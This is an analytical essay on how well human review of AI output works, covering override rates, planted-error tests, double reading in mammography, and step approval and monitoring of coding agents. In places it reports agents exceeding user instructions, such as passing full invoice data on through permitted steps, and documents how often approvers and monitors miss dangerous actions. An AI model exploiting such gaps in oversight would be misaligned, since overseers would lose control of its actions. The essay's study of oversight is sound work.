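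It isn't clear what review EY Canada's report on loyalty-card fraud was supposed to receive. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, followed up every citation, as its *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes. It found that 16 of the 27 were hallucinated, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. EY's report named two partners and a senior manager as its authors. EY withdrew the report and said it was looking into how it came to be published, as Information Age reported.

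Hobson (2026) notes in *The human in the loop* that EY had publicised its growing AI revenue and the 15,000 staff working on AI projects for clients. Hobson asks whether a firm that celebrates AI use this way gives its staff enough reason to check the results. This is speculation about EY, but a manager who counts AI projects but not checked footnotes will probably get more projects rather than more checking.

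### Errors that escaped

In the Sullivan & Cromwell, Deloitte and EY cases, someone outside the organisation found the errors. Such cases show that review can fail, but not how often, because nobody hears about the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose 20 policyholders complain about serious errors in the insurer's reports. The AI may have made 500 errors and the reviewers caught 480, or it may have made 20 and they caught none.

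The number of scandals is also hard to interpret without the number of documents. In July 2025, when the database held 206 cases, MPR News (2025) quoted Charlotin as suspecting there were "many, many, many more". In November 2026, he told Robert that there weren't that many, all things considered. Both statements could be right, because the true number of cases could be several times the recorded number and still be a tiny fraction of court filings.

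A systematic search gives a better idea of how many errors get through. GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. It found invented citations in at least 53 of them, or about 1.3%, although each paper had passed three or more reviewers, according to Fortune (2026). Naito cites a figure of about 5% for papers with at least two likely invented references at NeurIPS and a security conference. The result therefore seems to depend heavily on the detection method. s can't be calculated from either figure, because nobody counted the invented citations that reviewers caught.

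### How to tell whether review is real

The insurer can start by measuring how long its reviewers spend on each report. Reviewers who approve reports faster than anyone could read them aren't reading them. An average can hide this. A reviewer who spends two seconds on nine reports out of ten and five minutes on the tenth averages 32 seconds. The insurer should look at the individual times, and at whether the reviewer opened the policy and the photographs. Long times don't prove much, because a reviewer can leave a report on the screen while answering email.

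The override rate, the share of items that reviewers change or reject, is as ambiguous as a count of corrections. A low rate can mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking. If reviewers rightly override 35 of the 10,000 reports, they may have caught 70% of 50 serious errors or 7% of 500.

A high override rate can mislead too. Reviewers who know that managers are watching it could reject a few reports at random to look diligent. This would raise the rate, but the reviewers would catch hardly any more errors and might spoil some good reports.

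A spot check makes the override rate more useful. If careful readers examine a random sample of reports before the usual review, they can estimate e separately. Since e·s can't exceed the override rate, s can't exceed the override rate divided by e. In the earlier example, 15 errors in a sample of 299 put the true rate between roughly 3% and 8%. Even if the true rate is only 3%, reviewers who override 0.35% of reports can have caught at most 12% of the errors.

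The most direct test is to plant known errors among the real reports. Suppose the insurer plants 40 and the reviewers catch 12. The estimate of s is 12/40, or 0.3, with a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.47. If the reviewers catch real errors at the same rate, they will correct about 150 of the 500 and leave about 350, though the number left could plausibly be from about 265 to 415. To halve the interval, the insurer would need to plant about 160 errors.

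This interval is wide, but it rules out both the 70% that the insurer might have assumed and the possibility that the reviewers never look at anything. If they had caught none of the 40, s could still be as high as about 7%.

The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones. Planting forty misspelt names would do little to show whether reviewers notice missing exclusion clauses. Reviewers also mustn't know which reports contain planted errors or when the test is running, since they would probably read more carefully during it. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that the reviewers miss before the reports go out.

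If the score is low, the insurer could find out why by giving the same reviewers a similar set of planted errors with 15 minutes per report, the full file and no quota. If s rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the working conditions were the main problem, and the insurer needs more reviewers or fewer reports. If s stays at 0.3, the reviewers may be anchoring on the AI's account or may not know enough to see the mistakes, and more time wouldn't help.

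### Where errors are cheap

Light review can be reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. Leiva would let AI route packages by fixed rules on its own, involve a person in unusual returns, and leave the final decision to a human where law or ethics requires it.

Suppose the insurer pays someone $3 to read a report. With e = 0.05 and s = 0.7, each reading fixes 0.035 errors on average, so the insurer pays about $86 per corrected error. If fixing a bad report later costs less than that, a full check isn't worth the money.

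But someone other than the company can end up paying for an error. Cigna used to pay for a nerve test without reviewing the claims, so a mistake cost Cigna a few hundred dollars. In 2014, it considered adding the test to the PXDX list and estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. After Cigna added the test, patients had to pay for any wrong denial.

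A right of appeal doesn't make such errors reversible if few people use it. If only 5% of patients appeal, and wrongly denied patients are no more likely to appeal than the rest, then 95% of the wrong denials stand.

Naito also considers the argument that nominal oversight is acceptable if AI makes fewer errors than people do. Naito replies that where errors cause severe harm, the total number of failures matters, and it can rise even as the error rate falls. If the insurer's AI halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5% but writes 30,000 reports instead of 10,000, the number of bad reports rises from 500 to 750. The total is worth tracking, but a rise doesn't by itself make nominal oversight unacceptable, because the 20,000 extra reports may do enough good to outweigh the harm from the 250 extra bad ones.

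An insurer that decides on light review can still choose how to use the time. With 100 hours, its staff could glance at all 10,000 reports for 36 seconds each or read 300 randomly chosen reports for 20 minutes each. Glancing at every report would catch some obvious blunders. The careful readings would leave 9,700 reports unseen, but would let the insurer estimate its error rate and judge whether errors are rare and cheap enough for light review.

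## What does a second reader add?

If one reviewer misses 30% of the serious errors, the insurer could pay a second person to read every report. How much this helps depends on how many of those missed errors the second person catches. The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening, because many European programmes have two people read every mammogram.

### How screening programmes learn what they missed

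Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If the two disagree, many programmes ask a third reader or a small group to make the final decision, which is called arbitration. The programme records each reader's decision separately, so researchers can work out what one reader would have found alone.

The further tests, which may include a biopsy, show which recalls were justified. Doctors discover missed cancers later, when some of the women whom the readers cleared develop symptoms before their next screening. These cancers are called interval cancers, and researchers can count them using medical records and cancer registries. Hardly any other kind of review has as good a count of its misses.

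The count of interval cancers includes some that weren't visible at the screening, so no reader could have found them. It also leaves out cancers that were visible but grow so slowly that nobody notices them until the next screening or later.

### One reader and two in the Netherlands

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 consecutive screenings in the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each mammogram without seeing each other's decision, which is called blinded double reading. The programme had no arbitration, so it recalled a woman if either radiologist recommended it.

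The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. False recalls rose from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 women. The second readers' additional recalls included about 6.5 false recalls for each cancer found, compared with 3.8 for the first readers.

The 82 additional cancers tended to be less dangerous. Of the invasive ones, 59% were the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first readers found. Finding such cancers early may save lives, but Coolen and colleagues note that some might never have harmed the woman.

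The first readers also knew that a colleague would read every mammogram after them. If this made them less careful, a radiologist working alone would have found more than 616 cancers, so having a second reader added fewer than 82.

### Why two readers miss the same things

Suppose each reader misses a share m of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a share m². But errors that are hard for one person to see are usually hard for another, so the share that both miss is typically larger:

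share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two readers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the readers always miss the same errors. To derive the formula, we score each reader 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has mean m and variance m(1 − m), and the covariance of the two scores is the share of errors missed by both minus m². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives ρ, and solving for the share missed by both gives the formula.

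With m = 0.3, one reader misses 150 of the insurer's 500 errors. A second reader whose misses are unrelated to the first reader's would reduce this to 45. At ρ = 0.5, about 98 errors remain, so the second reader reads 10,000 reports to catch 52 more errors. At ρ = 1, the second reader catches none of the errors the first reader missed.

The Dutch figures suggest that ρ = 0.5 is realistic. Follow-up revealed 162 interval cancers, and the programme found another six because the radiographers who took the images had marked them as suspicious. Of 866 known cancers, the first readers therefore missed 250, and the second readers caught only a third of those, leaving 168 that both missed. Assuming the second readers missed the same share overall as the first, both would have missed only about 72 if their misses were unrelated. The actual 168 implies a correlation of about 0.54.

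Some of this correlation comes from cancers that nobody could have seen. If half of the interval cancers were invisible at the screening, ρ for the rest would be about 0.4. Both radiologists could also see the radiographer's opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Ignoring the correlation can make a double check look far better than it is. Suppose the insurer's two handlers each find 350 errors, and 298 of these are the same. Capture–recapture, a common way to estimate the total number of errors, multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives about 411. Since the handlers found 402 different errors between them, the insurer would conclude that only about nine remain. But capture–recapture assumes that the handlers' misses are unrelated. If the misses were correlated at ρ = 0.5, the handlers would produce the same counts with about 98 errors remaining.

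### Seeing the first reader's decision

Readers are even less independent if the second can see what the first decided. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues studied this in the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres (*Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 2021). For about a third of the women, the centres' software hid the first reader's decision and showed only the word "Entered".

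When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, second readers who could see that decision also recalled her 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for blinded second readers. When the first reader had cleared her, both groups recalled her about 2.3% of the time. Seeing the first decision therefore made second readers more likely to agree with a recall, but not with an all-clear.

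Centres always arbitrated when the two readers disagreed, but many didn't when both wanted a recall. A second reader who goes along with the first reader's mistaken recall can therefore prevent an arbitration that might have caught the false alarm.

Centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision and 4.16% when the second reader was not, and they found about the same number of cancers. Blinding may not explain all of the difference in recalls, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though a first reader has no earlier decision to see. The centres that used blinding may have been more reluctant to recall women.

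Blinding seems to have helped more in a Dutch programme without arbitration. According to Cooper and colleagues, the programme's readers found 83% of cancers with blinding and 76% without it, though blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

How much second readers defer may depend on how experienced the first reader is compared with them. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish screenings in which the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less often with colleagues who had less.

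de Vries and colleagues found no sign that pairs who agreed more often detected fewer cancers. But they had only 11 readers and no data on interval cancers, so they could easily have missed an effect. An insurer's junior handlers might likewise defer to a senior colleague, and hiding the senior colleague's decision costs almost nothing.

### Settling disagreements

A second reader also raises false alarms, which can leave more reports wrong than one reader would. Suppose each of the insurer's two handlers flags 2% of the good reports, their false alarms are unrelated, and their misses have ρ = 0.5. If the insurer changes every report that one handler flags, it leaves 150 errors and spoils 190 good reports, a total of 340 wrong reports. If it changes every report that either handler flags, it leaves 98 errors and spoils 376 good reports, a total of 474.

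Arbitration can prevent this. Suppose a third person takes the 477 reports that only one handler flagged and checks them against the policy and the photographs. If this arbiter dismisses 90% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real errors, only about 149 reports end up wrong.

But much of the improvement comes from the arbiter. If the same arbiter checked all 540 reports flagged by a single handler, about 204 reports would end up wrong. The second handler's 10,000 readings therefore prevent only about 55 more errors, so an insurer with a limited budget should probably pay for the arbiter first.

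### Using AI to decide who needs two readers

A programme could save a lot of work by using a second reader only where one is likely to help. Researchers in Sweden tested this in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

In the AI group, a commercial system gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A radiologist still read every examination, but Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the total amount of reading fell by 44%.

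*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. In the table, sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the readers cleared.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
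|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Gommers and colleagues allowed the interval cancer rate to be up to 20% higher with AI-supported reading. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed.

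This result leaves open whether AI-supported reading leads to fewer interval cancers, the same number or more. The 95% interval includes 1, and a gap this size could easily arise by chance if the two methods were equally good (p = 0.41). The data are also compatible with a rate 18% higher with AI support, which would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women. Whether that risk is worth taking to save 44% of the reading is a value judgement that depends partly on what else the radiologists could do with the time.

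The difference in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 76 more detections and only 11 fewer interval cancers. AI-supported reading therefore probably found some cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected for at least two years.

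Finding those cancers sooner could be very valuable, but some of them might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the view that finding them sooner is valuable, because most of the extra cancers were invasive but small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but harmless cancers can also be small and invasive, so only longer follow-up can settle the question.

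We also can't tell which part of the AI's role mattered. It determined who got a second reader and marked suspicious areas for all the readers, and the trial had no group in which one radiologist worked alone without AI. The trial therefore doesn't show that a programme could safely drop the second reader for low-risk women and leave the remaining radiologist unaided.

Screening programmes could go further and leave low-risk examinations to the AI alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, which estimated that AI triage could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. Under this selective check, no radiologist would read the low-risk examinations, so none could notice a cancer the AI had missed there.

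### AI as the second reader

AI can also replace the second reader entirely. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI assessed the same mammograms independently, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers. One radiologist plus the AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 0% to 9% for the increase in detected cancers. The AI was therefore a good substitute for the second radiologist, but perhaps no better.

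*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what happens when the AI and a human disagree. The researchers replaced the original second reader's decision with an AI's on the past mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases where each centre's rules required it.

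After arbitration, the human–AI pairs found 49.2% of cancers with a specificity of 96.8%, and the human pairs found 48.0% with a specificity of 96.5%. The AI was non-inferior on both measures, with a margin of five percentage points. These detection rates aren't comparable with the 81% in the Dutch programme, because Warren and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening, three years later, as misses.

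The arbiters were essential because they overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 recalls in which the AI had flagged a woman without cancer. But they also overruled 93 recalls of women who had cancer. The original readers had also missed 80 of these cancers, which were found only between screenings or at the next one.

These 80 cases show that the programme lost chances to find cancers earlier. The first reader or the AI had flagged about 124 of the 371 cancers found later, but only about 31 were still marked for recall after arbitration. Before arbitration, the AI seemed able to find cancers years earlier than two human readers could, but arbitration removed almost all of this advantage.

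The arbiters often had good reasons to overrule the AI. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbiter who looked there would have seen nothing suspicious. But in another 24, it had marked only the cancer. The arbiters knew which opinion came from the AI, and most said afterwards that they only "somewhat trusted" it.

These arbiters sometimes rejected correct AI suggestions, whereas radiologists in other experiments have followed wrong ones too readily. This may be because over 90% of the cases the arbiters saw were cancer-free, so doubting a flag was usually correct. An insurer's arbiter could learn the same habit and dismiss the few flags that matter most.

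Replacing the second reader with AI cut human readings by 46% rather than half, because the AI couldn't process 8.7% of the women's mammograms. Arbitrations rose by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by about 40%.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* found that replacing one radiologist with AI in an Australian programme reduced reading by 41% and led to fewer recalls, but also to slightly fewer detected cancers.

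### AI as a third reader

Keeping both radiologists and adding AI should find more cancers but also create more work. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tried this with 15,356 women in Germany. The two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a group then discussed every case that either radiologist or the AI had flagged.

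The radiologists flagged 105 cancers and the AI added ten, an increase of 9.5%. To find these ten, the group had to discuss 861 more cases and recall 149 more women, of whom 139 didn't have cancer. That is about 14 false recalls for each extra cancer, compared with between five and six for each cancer the radiologists had flagged.

The AI and the radiologists seemed to miss different types of cancer. The AI missed one of 14 invasive lobular cancers, a type that often forms no clear lump, while the average radiologist missed seven. But the AI missed four of 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, while the average radiologist missed two. The second comparison involves too few cancers to show a real difference. Still, a reader with different weaknesses adds more than an equally good one with the same weaknesses, because ρ is lower.

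Lehnen and colleagues also calculated that one radiologist plus the AI would have flagged 110 or 111 of the 115 cancers, more than the two radiologists did. The difference could be due to chance, and they didn't count interval cancers, so these figures leave out cancers that both radiologists and the AI missed.

The randomised EDITH trial, which started in England in November 2026, will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will compare standard double reading with AI as the second reader and with AI triage. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), at least one human will read every image and at least two will make the final decision about cancer. The researchers will do the main analysis before they have counted interval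 cancers, which requires more than three years of follow-up.

### What carries over to other AI output

The formula for shared misses applies to any kind of review, but the numbers from breast screening may not. They vary a lot even between screening programmes. In Warren and colleagues' study, using AI as the second reader increased arbitrations by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other, mainly because the centres had different rules about what to arbitrate. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI varies so much between studies that each new programme should test it locally.

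The insurer faces a harder problem than a screening programme because both of its handlers would start from the AI's report, whereas the blinded radiologists formed their opinions from the image itself. Even if the handlers never see each other's decisions, both may accept the same wrong statement about a burst pipe, so ρ could be well above 0.5. A third or fourth handler reading the same report might then add very little.

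For a more independent reading, one handler would have to assess the claim without opening the AI's report. That is expensive, so the insurer might do it only for the largest claims. A second AI system could do the same for less money, but it might make some of the same mistakes as the first, and the insurer would have to measure how many they share.

Ciurescu and colleagues' own review shows how a second reading can be independent and take fairly little work when the target is well defined. They first screened 1,743 publications by applying written rules to titles and abstracts, then screened them again with separately written rules that relied mostly on subject headings and keywords. The two methods disagreed about 250 publications. After checking these, the researchers added three eligible studies they had missed, in a review that finally included 26. The second method could find them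 because it used different information rather than repeating the first more carefully.

MASAI-style triage also needs a good risk score. Ciurescu and colleagues' pooled estimate implies that breast-screening AI gives a higher score to a woman with cancer than to a woman without it about 89% of the time. In Ahuja's tests, the comparable figure for the AI's stated confidence was only 63–65%. If the insurer used a score that weak, many of its worst reports would go to a single reader.

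Much AI output has no equivalent of a biopsy, so nobody can later count how often an arbiter was right about, say, the fairness of a settlement offer. Double reading is easier to extend to other medical images. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, for example, describes a Korean study that compared human–human and human–AI pairs reading photographs of the back of the eye for three diseases.

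The insurer also lacks anything as revealing as interval cancers. A policyholder who receives a wrong report may never notice, and many who do notice won't complain. But the insurer can measure how often both handlers miss the same error by planting identical errors in their work. If it plants 160 and both handlers miss 31, the joint miss rate is about 19%, with a 95% interval from roughly 14% to 26%. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, between about 70 and 130 of the 500 real errors would get past both handlers.

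## What does supervising the process guarantee about the result?

The people who read the AI's finished report can all miss the same error, however many there are. The insurer could instead involve people earlier, through process supervision, which has three main forms. In step approval, a handler approves the AI's plan for the kitchen claim, or approves each action before the AI takes it, such as opening the policy file. In live monitoring, the AI works without asking for approval while the handler watches and can stop it. With a validated procedure, the insurer thoroughly tests one way of producing reports, then checks only that the AI follows it.

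All three give evidence about how the AI made the report, not about whether the report is correct. An AI can open the right policy, study every photograph and ask permission at each step, and still mistake a slow leak for a burst pipe.

### Validated procedures

Manufacturers validate a process when they can't inspect its results well enough. For example, testing whether a sealed surgical instrument is sterile requires opening the packet, which ruins it. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would also need about 3 million tests without a failure to show that fewer than one instrument in a million carries a live microbe.

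The manufacturer can instead measure how fast the process kills microbes. If every D minutes of steam kills 90% of them, an instrument that starts with N₀ microbes has, on average, this many left after t minutes:

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

Suppose D is one minute and instruments arrive with 100 microbes each. After eight minutes, about one instrument in a million still has a live microbe on it. The manufacturer can measure D on heavily contaminated test pieces, where enough microbes survive to count, and then only has to confirm that each load got eight minutes of steam.

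This claim holds only under the conditions the manufacturer validated. If a dirtier supplier delivered instruments with 10,000 microbes each, the same eight minutes would leave about one in 10,000 unsterile, and the steam records would still look perfect. In its 2011 guidance *Process Validation*, the US Food and Drug Administration therefore asks drug makers to keep monitoring a process in routine production after designing it and showing that it works.

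An insurer could validate a particular model version with fixed instructions, a fixed set of documents to consult and a defined range of claims. But no known law predicts an AI's error rate from its settings the way the formula predicts sterility from minutes of steam, so the insurer has to measure it with a spot check. A check of 299 reports that finds no errors supports an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, which is far above one in a million.

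As with any spot check, the result goes out of date when the mix of claims changes. Suppose the AI gets 2.5% of reports wrong for simple claims, which make up 80% of the total, and 15% wrong for storm claims, which make up the other 20%. Its overall error rate is 5%. If storm claims rise to 60% of the total, the error rate doubles to 10%, even though the AI has followed the procedure every time.

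A new model also needs a new test. The insurer can run the old and new models on the same claims and compare the reports pair by pair. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends matched comparisons because they leave less uncertainty than separate samples. A new task needs its own evidence too, since an AI that has written thousands of good reports may still be bad at approving payments. Jarmak would give an AI more autonomy within one class of actions at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence about another.

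The test also has to be independent of the AI. Software developers commonly accept code once it passes its tests, but *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that passing is no longer independent evidence when the same AI writes both the code and the tests. If the AI misunderstands what the user wanted, it may write the same misunderstanding into the tests.

### Approving each step

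Most of the evidence on step approval comes from coding agents, which run commands and edit files on a user's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission for each action by default. The company's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), said that an automated classifier would review actions instead on most plans, and gave figures on how people had handled the permission requests.

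Users approved 97% of the permission requests. This could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

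The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic benefits when people let its agent run for longer, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, 13.6% is so low that even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when their own code was at risk, they would approve most of them.

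When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's figures, concludes from this that people excel at judging high-level plans. The rejection rate doesn't show that, because users may reject a plan after changing their minds about what they want, and nobody tested whether users would notice errors planted in the plans.

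Approving a plan also leaves much of the work unexamined. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction leads to about ten actions on average. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using AI agents for everyday tasks, measures plan quality and execution accuracy separately.

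### Steps that are harmless one at a time

Even a careful approver can still allow harm that comes from a combination of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver can't see the problem from the request alone.

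They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Different groups saw different amounts of information.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
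| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Seeing the history seems to help a good deal, but people who saw it took about twice as long. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. Comparing the last two groups, the adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

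Half of the requests were unsafe, so an insurer would probably see lower detection rates because of the low-prevalence effect.

Letting people set rules in advance can reduce the number of approval requests, but they may also block fewer unwanted actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. People who first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, saw 11 requests on average instead of 18, but their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

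The rules did little, because people chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action individually. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study doesn't establish the reason. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. One of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and many may have welcomed.

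People who check the product carefully don't necessarily check the steps. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. An insurer's claims handlers could read every report and never notice that the AI had sent a policyholder's medical records to a repair firm.

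### What changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% of turns (the work the agent does between messages from the user) to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

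That may well be right, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many mistakes people caught. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces Anthropic's list of reasons for interrupting. The most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these shares also hold for experienced users, they step in with context or corrections in about 3% of turns, but nobody counted the turns where they should have stepped in and didn't.

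Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ambiguity in 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were growing less careful. One of their reasons is that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. But the AI agents received updates during this period, and better code would deserve more approvals and fewer comments.

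### Watching and taking over late

Live monitoring requires people to stay alert while little happens, and people are bad at this. In the late 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a clock face in small steps and report its rare double jumps. Their detection rate dropped sharply within the first 30 minutes, as *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* recounts. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It can add to the low-prevalence effect, since an AI's supervisor may be both tired of watching and used to seeing nothing wrong.

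Drivers who supervise automated cars have the same job, and watching the road doesn't ensure that they intervene in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable self-driving system on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path, such as a stationary vehicle. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits and the car had reminded drivers to watch the road. These drivers saw the object but seem to have expected the car to avoid it.

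Taking over also takes time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 50 metres in the shorter time and over 700 in the longer.

An insurance claims handler who looks up from other work has to find out what the AI is doing, decide whether it is wrong and stop it before it does harm. Stopping it doesn't help if it has already emailed the homeowner a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also found that how closely people watch depends partly on time and fatigue, which are unrelated to the danger.

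Unlike a car on a motorway, software can safely wait. The insurer can make the AI pause before any irreversible action, so that even a slow supervisor has time to step in. Few pauses might be needed. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, though it relied on Claude to classify them. The pause must also be enforceable. Jarmak distinguishes a gate that blocks the action from a review that records an objection but lets the system carry on.

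### Do sound steps lead to right answers?

People often take a sensible process as evidence of a correct result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one, and only half of the affected users noticed.

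In a second study, 12 people judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the steps seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A third study, also with 12 people, tested an improved display based on requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

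*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) examined a related question in AI training. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 individual steps in AI-written solutions to mathematics problems. They used the labels to train a model that scores each step, and trained another model only on whether final answers were right. Each model then scored 1,860 attempted solutions to each test problem. The highest-scoring solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time with the model trained on steps, and 72.4% of the time with the model trained on final answers.

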